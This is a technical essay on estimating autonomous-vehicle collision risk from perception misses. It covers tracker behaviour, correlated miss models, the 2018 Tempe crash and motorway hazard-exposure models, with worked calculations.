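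Even where an object list exists, the planned path may not depend on it. The network can pass information about a pedestrian to its planning part without listing the pedestrian, and it can list a pedestrian and still plan a path through them. If there is no list, the perceived distance in the RSS rule is undefined, but an analyst can still alter the input and observe the planned path. Pham Cong and Ho halved the image resolution for an end-to-end camera planner. Restoring full resolution made the result worse in 42% of the cases where it changed the result, so the basic finding does not depend on object lists. This test measures sensitivity to image quality, but it does not give a miss rate.

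The remaining option is to score the planned path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares results for eight driving systems on NAVSIM, which scores planned paths on recorded data, and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no detectable relation to closed-loop performance (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). NAVSIM's combined score, which covers collisions, road boundaries and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. The collision component, which is the most relevant to a safety argument, had a correlation of only 0.45 because nearly all the systems scored close to the maximum, leaving little difference between them.

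Separate budgets for perception and planning also stop being meaningful for such a vehicle, because no test can determine which of the two failed. The analyst has to set a single budget for both and estimate the rate of dangerous paths directly, without the large stock of frame-level detection data that made the perception estimate attractive.

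## From missed frames to missed objects: tracking and correlated errors

A tracker can bridge a miss of a single frame, but a miss that lasts a second can remove a lorry from the planner's input. To estimate how often objects are missed from the rate of missed frames, an analyst needs to know how the tracker handles gaps and how strongly misses cluster. With a miss rate of 5%, the probability of missing an object in ten given consecutive frames is about one in ten trillion if misses are independent, and one in twenty if they always occur together.

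### How a tracker confirms, keeps and drops an object

In every frame, a tracker predicts where each tracked object should be, matches new detections to these predictions and corrects the tracks that have a match. A detection without a match may be a new object or a false alarm, so the tracker opens a provisional track. A common rule is to confirm the track, and pass it to the planner, after M detections in N frames. When a confirmed track has no matching detection, the tracker continues it by prediction alone, which is called coasting. After a set number of misses, it deletes the track. In the stopped-car example of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

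Suppose a tracker requires three detections in five frames, and the detector misses 5% of frames at random. The probability of confirming an object within its first five frames is

1 − (10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵) = 0.9988

A false alarm that appears at one spot in 1% of frames, also at random, has only about a one in 100,000 chance of passing the same test. But the test delays the track by at least 0.2 seconds, the time between the first detection and the third at ten frames a second. A vehicle at 130 km/h covers 7 metres in that time, which is tolerable when it needs 100 metres to stop. If a child steps out half a second before the car arrives, however, only five frames show the child, and the planner has no track until the third at the earliest.

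If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² throughout a one-second gap in detections, a tracker that coasts at constant speed will place it 3 metres too far away by the end of the gap and overestimate its speed by 6 m/s. Coasting can also prolong false detections. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes a method that fills gaps in a camera detector's output with data from a second type of sensor, and warns that the method can turn sporadic false detections into continuous ones.

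Two laboratories could test the same software on the same recordings and report different miss rates if they count misses differently. According to *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), test designers have to specify whether a single missed frame in the middle of a track counts as a miss, since it may be irrelevant to the driving. They also have to specify how to treat computing time at the start of a track and the fade-out at its end.

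### If every frame were independent

Let p be the probability of a miss in one frame and k the number of consecutive misses after which the tracker drops an object. If misses are independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of missing k given frames is

P(k misses) = p^k

For p = 0.05 and k = 10 this is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. Some trackers drop an object after a certain number of misses within a window, even if they are not consecutive. The probability is then a binomial tail, the sum over all the ways of reaching that number:

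P(at least m misses in n frames) = Σ_{j=m}^{n} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of n. For eight misses in ten frames, the result is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is 16,000 times the probability of ten in a row.

A run of ten misses could start at many points in an approach of sixty frames, so the probability of at least one such run is higher, at about 5 × 10⁻¹². An earlier example allowed a vehicle to fail in one of 20 million encounters, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. This detector would meet that requirement by a factor of 10,000.

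The margin disappears without the independence assumption. Consecutive frames show the same lorry in the same light from almost the same distance, and a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Consecutive outputs may also share input data. The *nuScenes* (2019) detection task lets a detector use the last half second of sensor data, so two outputs a tenth of a second apart can share four fifths of their input.

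### The worst case

An analyst who can't justify independence can do without it. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, do so for a deliberately simple vehicle. It drives at constant speed on a straight single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes appear. When the estimated distance to the nearest object falls below a threshold c, it brakes fully, and it needs a distance b to stop. Between c and b, the perception system produces k estimates, and the vehicle hits the object only if all k of them put it beyond the threshold. Treating each such estimate as a miss,

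P(collision) ≤ P(miss in all k frames) ≤ min_j P(miss in frame j)

The second step holds because a detector that misses every frame also misses the frame with the lowest miss rate. The two sides are equal when the detector misses every frame whenever it misses that one.

The bound needs only single-frame miss rates, which ordinary tests measure. In the paper's example, the road has fewer than one object per 100 km, and the system misses fewer than one in 1,000 objects in the frame nearest the object. The vehicle therefore has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre, or one in 100,000 km. The German motorway baseline was one accident in 12.7 million kilometres. To prove that rate on the same road with this bound, the developer would have to show a miss rate below eight in a million in the easiest frame. Because the worst-case bound does not account for the many chances to detect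 each object, detection must be close to perfect in at least one frame.

For the detector with a 5% miss rate in every frame, the probability of missing the object in all ten given frames is at most 0.05. The guarantee is weaker over a whole approach of sixty frames, which contains three misses on average. If these misses always came in blocks of ten, 30% of approaches would contain such a block.

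Vaicenavicius and colleagues also use the independence formula, but to show that a vehicle is unsafe. They expect errors in neighbouring frames to be positively correlated, which makes independence the most favourable plausible case. If the product of the miss rates exceeds the target, the vehicle fails, but a product below the target does not show that it is safe.

### Easy and hard objects

The true answer lies somewhere between these extremes, and the simplest model of the middle divides objects into easy and hard. Suppose the detector misses 1% of objects in 90% of their frames, perhaps because they have an unusual shape. For the average miss rate to stay at 5%, it must miss the other 99% of objects in a fraction q of frames:

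0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × q = 0.05, so q = 0.0414

If frames are independent for any one object, the probability of ten misses in a row is

0.01 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.99 × 0.0414¹⁰ = 0.0035 + 0.00000000000001 ≈ 0.0035

This is 36 billion times the result under independence, although the average miss rate is the same. It exceeds the requirement of 5 × 10⁻⁸ by a factor of 70,000. Nearly all of the risk comes from the hard objects, so halving the miss rate for easy objects would almost halve the reported average but barely change the risk. Over a full approach of sixty frames, 99% of the hard objects have at least one run of ten misses, so the probability per encounter rises to about 0.01.

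Objects probably don't fall into two neat groups. The beta-binomial model gives each object its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b:

P(k misses) = Π_{i=0}^{k−1} (a + i) / (a + b + i)

In a beta-binomial model, the average miss rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation between misses in two frames of the same object is ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1). In the two-group example, this correlation is 0.15. With the same average and correlation, the beta-binomial model gives a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for ten misses, about a hundredth of the two-group result. An analyst who has measured both the miss rate and the correlation between frames can still be wrong by a factor of 100, because the probability of ten misses depends on how many objects the detector misses almost all the time, which those two measurements don't determine.

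### Misses that start and stop

Some misses have a temporary cause, such as glare or a lamp post in front of a cyclist. A two-state Markov chain describes these better. In each frame the object is either detectable or not, and the probability of switching depends only on the current state. If s is the probability that a miss continues into the next frame, then

P(k misses) = p × s^(k−1)

and a miss lasts 1 / (1 − s) frames on average. With s = 0.5, misses last only two frames on average, which sounds harmless, but the probability of ten in a row is 0.05 × 0.5⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁴. That is a billion times the figure for independent frames.

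The models differ most in how much benefit they predict from a tracker that waits longer before dropping an object. The table compares a tracker that drops an object after ten missed frames with one that drops it after twenty (two seconds).

| Model, average miss rate 5% | 10 misses in a row | 20 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| Beta-binomial, correlation 0.15 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
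| Markov, misses last two frames on average | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% of objects missed in 90% of frames | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Worst case | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The extra second of coasting reduces the risk a thousandfold if misses have temporary causes. If some objects are hard for the detector, it reduces the risk by a factor of three, and the tracker extrapolates their positions for two seconds without detections. A tracker also can't coast an object it never confirmed, and an object missed in 90% of frames has less than a 1% chance of producing three detections in any given five frames.

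Trackers themselves often assume independence. Instead of counting misses, some calculate the probability that a tracked object still exists. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show the effect with a car from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives. Their detector loses the car for three frames, probably because it is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light. Take a probability of existence of 0.999 before the gap and a miss rate of 0.05. With independent misses, the probability afterwards is

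0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

A tracker that assumes misses are independent would treat a car that is still there as probably gone after three misses in a row. In the Markov version that Motro and Ghosh propose, the probability of a miss is 0.025 after a detection and 0.525 after another miss. This makes three misses in a row for a real car 55 times as likely as under independence, and the estimated probability that the car exists stays at about 0.87.

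Modelling persistent misses made little difference in Motro and Ghosh's tests. Their measure was a common tracking score that combines misses, false alarms and mix-ups between objects. Modelling persistent misses raised the score from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong lidar detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Modelling persistent false alarms helped far more, raising the scores from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7. Motro and Ghosh suggest that few unexpected misses remained because the tracker already allowed for hidden objects and could use low-confidence detections. The score is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of persistent misses. The test contained 8,307 vehicle labels, so losing a car for three frames changes the count of misses by only 0.04% of that total.

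### What is known about the length of misses

Researchers have long known that misses cluster, but they publish miss rates far more often than miss lengths. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that neural-network detectors often fail to detect objects consistently in successive frames, even when little moves. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies single-frame gaps. It counts a frame as a miss if its confidence is below 0.6 and at most 90% of the previous frame's, and the frames before and after both have a confidence of at least 0.5. A dip from 0.65 to 0.58 therefore counts, although a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the object. The choice of threshold affects the length of gaps as well as their number.

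The evidence for clustering by visibility is better. KITTI sorts cars into easy, moderate and hard, according to their height in the image and how much of them is hidden or cut off. The strong detector that Motro and Ghosh used has an average precision of 89.5, 85.7 and 79.1 on the three levels, and their simpler one has 65.3, 54.5 and 49.9. Distant and partly hidden cars stay that way for many frames, so a difference like this produces long gaps in detection. But these scores are averages within each level, so they don't show how long any gap lasts or what share of cars the detector almost never finds.

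Weather and light have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose the miss rate is 2% in clear weather and 62% in heavy rain, and 5% of approaches take place in heavy rain. The average is again 5%. Even if misses are independent from frame to frame within each kind of weather, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴. Salay and colleagues account for this by splitting the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors by the conditions that affect perception, and weighting each part by how often its condition occurs. This removes the correlation caused by conditions the analyst has listed, but not correlation from unrecorded causes, such as an odd paint colour.

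Simulation gives clearer evidence of how much the length of a miss matters to a vehicle. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) replaced the perception part of Apollo, an open-source driving program, with a model that outputs the true objects with some deleted. A two-state Markov chain controlled the deletions, with average durations of up to ten seconds. The vehicle had to approach a slower car, follow it and stop behind it at a red light, and each setting ran at least 30 times. More frequent detection reduced collisions until the car was visible about 75% of the time, after which the success rate stayed flat. The longest detection gap in a run had a much stronger effect, and vehicles with poor detection could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

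The researchers chose the gaps in that experiment, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real detectors produce long ones. Piazzoni and colleagues described dependence in space and time as relatively under-explored.

### Recording the right data

Recall and average precision can't reveal long gaps in detection, because they don't depend on the order of frames. Shuffling the frames of a recording would break up the long gaps but leave both scores unchanged. To measure how misses cluster, a developer needs continuous recordings with a label in every frame, an identity for each object that lasts for the whole encounter, and labels that continue while the object is partly hidden. The developer should also store distance, visibility, weather and light with each label. The developer can then calculate the share of frames missed and the length of every gap for each object.

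Public data only partly meet these needs. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, with two labelled frames per second and a visibility level for every object. This is enough to compare miss rates by object and by visibility. But a gap shorter than half a second can fall between two labelled frames, and the tracker in the example drops an object after one second without a detection, a period that covers only two labelled frames.

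Given suitable data, an analyst can distinguish misses with temporary causes from misses of hard objects by taking all misses that have lasted a certain number of frames and calculating the share that continue into the next. If frames are independent, the share is 5% at every length. In the Markov example, it is always 50%. In the two-group example, it is 20% after one missed frame, 75% after two and 89% after three, then settles near 90% because almost all the objects still being missed are hard ones. A rising share suggests that longer coasting will not help much.

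The number of different objects in the data limits what such a check can find. The KITTI recordings that Motro and Ghosh used contain 281 vehicles. If 1% of vehicles are hard to detect, a set of this size would contain about three of them on average and would have a 6% chance of containing none, even with thousands of labels. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) warns that counting frames from one sequence as separate evidence overstates how much evidence there is.

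The developer can also skip the model and test the tracker's output directly, by counting the encounters in which no track existed at the last point where braking would have prevented a collision. This count automatically includes the effects of every form of clustering. But it gives up the apparently larger sample that frame data provides, because each encounter counts once instead of sixty times.

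### Error rates inside a model of the drive

Another approach feeds detector errors into a step-by-step model of the vehicle. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier assigns each label to each kind of object. It writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. In its example, a car on a road of 65 cells must stop just before a pedestrian on the pavement beside cell 57. At each step, the software draws a label at random from the matrix, and the controller responds by speeding up, slowing down or preparing to stop. The result is a Markov chain over the car's position and speed, which a standard program uses to calculate the probability of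 meeting the requirement.

The chain describes the motion of the car. The classification errors have no memory, because each step makes a fresh draw from the same matrix. For a car that starts at the top speed of ten cells per step, the calculation is short enough to check by hand. To stop in time, the car has to slow down in every step. It does so if the classifier reports a pedestrian or another object, which has a probability of 12/15, and in the last step it must report a pedestrian, with a probability of 10/15:

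(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

The paper prints this result as 0.895, which would mean that the car stops in about 90% of cases, but the correct figure is about 9%.

Assuming that errors are independent from frame to frame may make this car look worse than it is. If the classifier gave a pedestrian the same label throughout the approach, the car would stop in 10/15, or 67%, of cases. Correlated errors increase the risk when one good frame is enough to prevent a crash, as in the braking example of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, and reduce it when one bad frame is enough to cause a crash. Whether the independence assumption is optimistic or cautious therefore depends on how the controller uses the detections.

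Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray later introduced two matrices in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), one that varies with distance and one whose labels match the distinctions the planner needs. The first accounts for one cause of clustering, since detectors usually perform worse at long range. But a matrix that depends only on distance can't represent an object that is hard to detect at every distance.

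Temporal logic can also be used to check recordings for detection gaps. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a language for writing requirements, for example that if the detector reports a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8, the probability must not fall below 0.7 during the next second. The example recording satisfies this requirement only because no pedestrian in it exceeds 0.8. A detector that never reported a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8 would also pass, so the check needs a second rule about objects that are actually present. The paper's tool also found three frames with inconsistent labels for hidden objects, and such mistakes would distort any count of gap lengths.

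### The Tempe crash

A tracker can do harm even when the sensors keep detecting the object. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the vehicle's data and found that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but kept changing its classification of her.

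The software predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it had no history from which to calculate the object's speed. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
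| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the vehicle's lane, fully in its path |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but only the system's last two predictions put her in the vehicle's path. When the system first detected her, the vehicle was about 110 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. It could brake at up to 7 m/s², but the braking could build up only at a limited rate, so it would have needed a little over 40 metres to stop. By the time the system predicted a collision, the vehicle was about 22 metres from her.

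A second kind of smoothing then added another second of delay. To avoid hard braking for false alarms, the developers had programmed the system to suppress emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision, and it was designed in such cases to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The vehicle hit the woman at 63 km/h. A detector test that counted only whether an object had been reported would have recorded few misses in this encounter.

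The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The tracking fault is one part of the explanation. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can only reduce the impact.

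Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this type of failure in their simulator. The detector found a crossing pedestrian in every frame, but with a certain probability the tracker treated the detection as a new object. As that probability approached one half, the driving software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the vehicle did not brake. In the earlier runs behind a slower car, frequent short losses were easier to handle than rare long ones. That car was already in the vehicle's path, so the software could decide to brake from the car's position alone. It needs an estimate of a pedestrian's motion before it can brake for one who is about to enter the path.

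## From missed objects to collisions and injuries

When the tracker loses an object or never starts a track for it, the planner drives as if the object were not there. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether the vehicle is heading for the object, whether something still prevents the collision, and how hard the impact is. As a rate,

injuries per hour = lost objects per hour × P(danger | lost object) × P(collision | danger) × P(injury | collision)

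Analysts can estimate the probability of danger from recordings of traffic. Estimates of the probability of a collision have to account for late detection, hard braking and evasive action by other drivers, and those from published models differ by a factor of several thousand. Curves fitted to past crashes give the probability of injury at each impact speed.

### A failure rate for motorway driving

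The motorway model of Oboril and colleagues multiplies an error rate by the probability of a dangerous situation and adds up the results over several speed ranges:

λ = Σ_i p_i × λ_i × p_S,i

Here p_i is the share of driving time in speed range i, λ_i is the rate of severe misses, and p_S,i is the share of time in which a miss would be dangerous. A severe miss keeps the vehicle from braking when it must and could lead to severe or fatal injuries. The model defines a dangerous situation as one in which an error will cause a collision, so P(collision | danger) is one. Since λ_i already accounts for severity, only exposure remains to be estimated from traffic.

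For exposure, they use HighD, a set of drone recordings covering 150 hours of driving on German motorways. They count a situation as dangerous if the car ahead is braking or the time to collision is below five seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and they allow for the rear car accelerating at 2 m/s².

| Speed range (km/h) | Share of driving time | Car ahead braking | Car ahead accelerating, but close | Car ahead at constant speed, and close | Total dangerous | Share of time × total |
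|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.279 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.115 | 0.014 |

The last column adds up to 0.199, so a miss would be dangerous about a fifth of the time. The paper's requirements follow from this sum, although its text also gives the sum as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone. The middle range contributes 57% of the total because the vehicle spends most of its time there. The paper names the slowest range, 80 to 100 km/h, as the key contributor, but that range is the most dangerous only per hour of driving.

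The error rate comes from running the PointPillars detector on recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. No public perception dataset of motorway driving was large enough. The Lyft set has 25,200 frames, or 1.4 hours at five frames a second, and lacks detailed object speeds. Oboril and colleagues therefore assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that their own vehicle was driving at the speed limit. On these assumptions the detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total:

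17 missed frames ÷ 1.4 hours = 12.1 missed frames per hour

12.1 × 0.199 = 2.4 failures per hour, or one every 0.41 hours

The paper gives 1,523 seconds, or 0.42 hours, so the calculation is correct apart from rounding. It gives the error rate as 12.1 errors per second, which cannot be right because the recordings have only five frames per second.

For a target of one failure in 10⁶ hours, the same formula gives at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.199 = 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour. The research detector would have to improve by a factor of 2.4 million.

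### Counting frames or counting events

That factor compares missed frames with a limit on failures, but a vehicle that fails to see a lorry for six frames hits it only once. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives the same error rate for a single miss of 500 frames as for a hundred misses of five frames each, although the two are very different on the road. They leave the duration of errors to future work.

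If each miss counts once, the rate is 3 / 1.4 = 2.1 events an hour, and the time between failures rises from 0.41 to 2.3 hours. This slightly overcorrects, because a dangerous situation can also begin during a miss. The three misses lasted 1.1 seconds on average. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a study by City, University of London and Intel, uses the same drone recordings and finds that the next hazard begins about 18 seconds after the last one ends. The chance that one begins within 1.1 seconds is about 6%, which raises the exposure from 0.20 to 0.25 and shortens the time between failures to 1.9 hours.

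Counting events makes the detector look almost five times better, but it still needs to improve by a factor of several hundred thousand. Counting events also reduces the apparent 17 data points to three.

### How often a miss would be dangerous

Popov and colleagues extracted more than 16,000 hazards from HighD, at speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. On average a hazard lasts 4.2 seconds and the gap to the next is 18.2 seconds, so hazards take up

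4.2 / (4.2 + 18.2) = 0.19

of the driving time. The motorway model has 0.176 for the same speeds. The agreement is reassuring about the data processing, but the two studies share authors, recordings and the five-second limit, so it is not independent confirmation. An earlier analysis of motorway driving by Li and colleagues, which Oboril and colleagues cite, put the share at around 45%. They also found that the speed distribution in HighD still changed noticeably with every recording they added, so even 150 hours do not represent German motorways well.

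Another problem is that 0.199 is a share of all driving time, including time on an empty road, but severe misses happen only when an object is within braking distance. The correct factor is the probability of danger given that an object is that close. If an object is within braking distance half the time, and all the dangerous situations fall in that half, the factor is about 0.4 and the estimated failure rate doubles. Treating every missed vehicle as stationary, by contrast, overstates the failure rate because it counts too many misses as severe. Oboril and colleagues suggest a separate branch of the model for stationary obstacles, weighted by how often a vehicle approaches one.

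The motorway example also uses one miss rate for all speeds, although the relevant rate probably rises with speed. The argument for a single rate is that a sensor works equally well at any speed, as long as its range exceeds the vehicle's stopping distance. But detectors usually get worse with distance well before the limit of their range, and a faster vehicle depends on detections farther away.

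### When misses and danger have the same cause

Multiplying an average error rate by an average exposure is correct only if the two are independent, as Oboril and colleagues assume they are. Rain can blur a camera image and also lengthen braking distances. In dense traffic, cars block each other from view and also drive closer together. Night can have the opposite effect on a motorway, because cameras detect less but there is also less traffic. The following invented figures show how such dependence changes the result.

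| Condition | Share of driving | Severe misses per 1,000 hours | Share of time dangerous | Failures per 1,000 hours of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, light traffic | 60% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Clear day, dense traffic | 20% | 4 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Night | 12% | 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Rain | 8% | 20 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the average miss rate of 3.6 per 1,000 hours by the average exposure of 0.19 gives 0.68 failures. Multiplying the two within each condition and adding the results gives 1.03, about 50% more, and more than half of these failures happen in the rain.

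In the motorway model, dependence can raise the true failure rate to at most about five times the calculated one, because exposure is already 0.199 and cannot exceed one. The error can be much larger for rare hazards. Suppose a detector misses one vehicle in a thousand on average, but half of the lorries lying on their sides across the lane. Such a lorry is dangerous because it blocks the road, and its unusual appearance makes it hard to detect. Using the average miss rate would understate the risk from these lorries by a factor of 500.

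An analyst can avoid this by calculating the product separately for each condition. The general form of the motorway model allows this, although the worked example uses only one set of conditions. Putze and colleagues, in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), add up the probabilities of all combinations of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event that lead to a harm. The sum is an upper limit on the probability of that harm, even if the combinations overlap, but only if the analyst has identified every combination that can cause it.

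Neither approach gives the miss rate in rain or the exposure at night. Popov and colleagues concede that a hazardous environment may also be especially difficult for perception, and that overlooked hazards may differ in kind from easily detected ones. Their model nevertheless uses a single miss probability for all hazards.

### What can still prevent the collision

A late detection often leaves time to brake. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary lorry and detects it t seconds after the last moment at which full braking would have been enough. Its impact speed is

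v_impact = √(2 × a × v × t)

where v is its speed and a its braking. At 130 km/h and 8 m/s², the result is as follows.

| Delay beyond the last moment | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 27 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 39 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 61 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 87 km/h |

A planner that normally brakes well before the last moment can still avoid a collision after a short delay. Kaul and colleagues write that after a miss, the vehicle must brake harder once it detects the object, and that replanning can compensate for some errors.

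In simulations, vehicles have crashed even after detecting an object they had missed, because they braked too late. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a vehicle on a motorway lost track of the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds and, after detecting it again, collided with it in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the car as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. In one crash in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the Apollo driving software detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames during four seconds of the approach. It then detected the pedestrian in every frame from about half a second before impact, but braked too late.

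The 27.3% applies to runs designed to provoke trouble, not to all such gaps on real motorways. Still, it shows that P(collision | danger) can be well below one and far too large to ignore.

### Hazards as a process in time

Popov and colleagues replace the single multiplication with a model in which the vehicle moves between states. The vehicle starts in normal driving. After a random time a hazard begins, and the vehicle either perceives it or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can cause an accident, disappear by itself, or turn into a late detection, which can still end in an accident. A hazard that the vehicle perceives in time can also cause an accident if the driving software responds wrongly. A standard program calculates the probability of an accident within a given number of hours. The random times follow exponential distributions. These fit the HighD data poorly, but they let the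 program finish in seconds, whereas a random simulation would take days.

The main result is easy to check by hand. With one hazard every 22.4 seconds, a vehicle meets 160 an hour, or 1.46 million in the 9,100 hours (just over a year) that the study considers. If it overlooks one in 10,000, and an overlooked hazard causes an accident with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, the expected number of accidents is

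1.46 × 10⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.016

This agrees with the study's figure of almost 2%. Popov and colleagues say the result compares unfavourably with human drivers, which is true if the comparison is with human rates of fatal accidents. But a 2% chance in 9,100 hours is one accident in about 450,000 hours, less than a third of the German motorway baseline rate.

However, the value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ is an assumption. It combines two accident probabilities for which the study had no data, one while the hazard is still overlooked and one after it is detected late. If every overlooked hazard caused an accident, as in the motorway model, the same vehicle would have an accident every 62 hours.

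The choice matters just as much for the research detector. With its three misses in 1.4 hours and an exposure of 0.25, the three values give these results:

| P(collision \| danger) | Where it comes from | Hours between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definition in the motorway model | 1.9 |
| 0.27 | Simulated motorway following | 6.9 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Assumption by Popov and colleagues | 17,000 |

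The lowest value is less surprising given how this model defines a hazard, which is any moment when the time to collision could fall below five seconds. Human drivers get through 160 of these an hour without noticing most of them, so a collision should rarely follow. A stricter definition would give a lower exposure and a higher probability of collision. The motorway model uses the broad definition but treats collision as certain, which makes it very pessimistic on this point.

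The assumed values also determine which component appears to matter most. When Popov and colleagues let the driving software respond wrongly to one perceived hazard in a million, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours rose above 80%. They conclude that the safety-monitoring software must be extremely reliable. But the driving software has 1.46 million opportunities to respond wrongly, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, while the assumed probability of overlooking a hazard and then crashing is only 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hazard. If the 27% from the simulation were used instead, perception errors would cause 27 times as many accidents as wrong responses.

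One of the study's findings is an artefact of its model, in which the probability of an accident does not depend on how long a hazard remains overlooked. Overlooking a hazard for 3.2 seconds instead of 0.8 therefore made no visible difference to safety, and Popov and colleagues suggest that developers need not estimate this delay precisely. A real vehicle at 115 km/h, however, covers about 100 metres in 3.2 seconds.

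In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) extended the model to eight conditions, which combine junctions or open road, fast or slow driving, and braking or not braking. They estimated the 56 possible transitions between them from a private dataset of human driving, in which seven of the transitions never occurred. In the model, misses affected serious accidents most in fast driving between junctions, so a developer with a limited budget should improve perception there first. They still had to assume the accident probabilities, and varied them to see how much they mattered. They warn that once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate directly, putting the same data through the model would give a less certain answer. They recommend the model for early design and for dividing the allowed failures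 among components.

### Driving with injected errors

A simulator can estimate P(collision | danger) for a particular planner, accounting for everything the planner does after a late detection. Simulating camera images and lidar points is slow and not very realistic, so some researchers leave out the sensors. Instead, they use software called a perception error model to add errors to the simulator's true list of objects.

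Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such models from real data in *PEM*. The same group had hand-crafted its earlier models to explore particular variations, such as different detection rates. They ran Apollo's perception software on the nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the labels. They divided the area around the vehicle into cells 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and distinguished four levels of visibility. For each combination of cell and visibility level, they estimated how likely a detected object is to remain detected, how likely a missed one is to reappear, and how large the position errors are. Where a cell had little data, they drew on data from neighbouring cells.

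Apollo then drove three scenarios 500 times with each of three sensor sets. The table gives the share of runs in which the vehicle came within a metre of the obstacle, which the researchers consider as severe as a collision.

| Sensors | Pedestrian steps onto the road | Slower car ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

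The camera system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did. It failed because it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner did not anticipate the collision. Counting only misses would not have revealed this. The camera system did better with both obstacles present than with the pedestrian alone, because the slower car made the vehicle drive more slowly. Adding up the risks of the separate scenarios would have given the opposite result.

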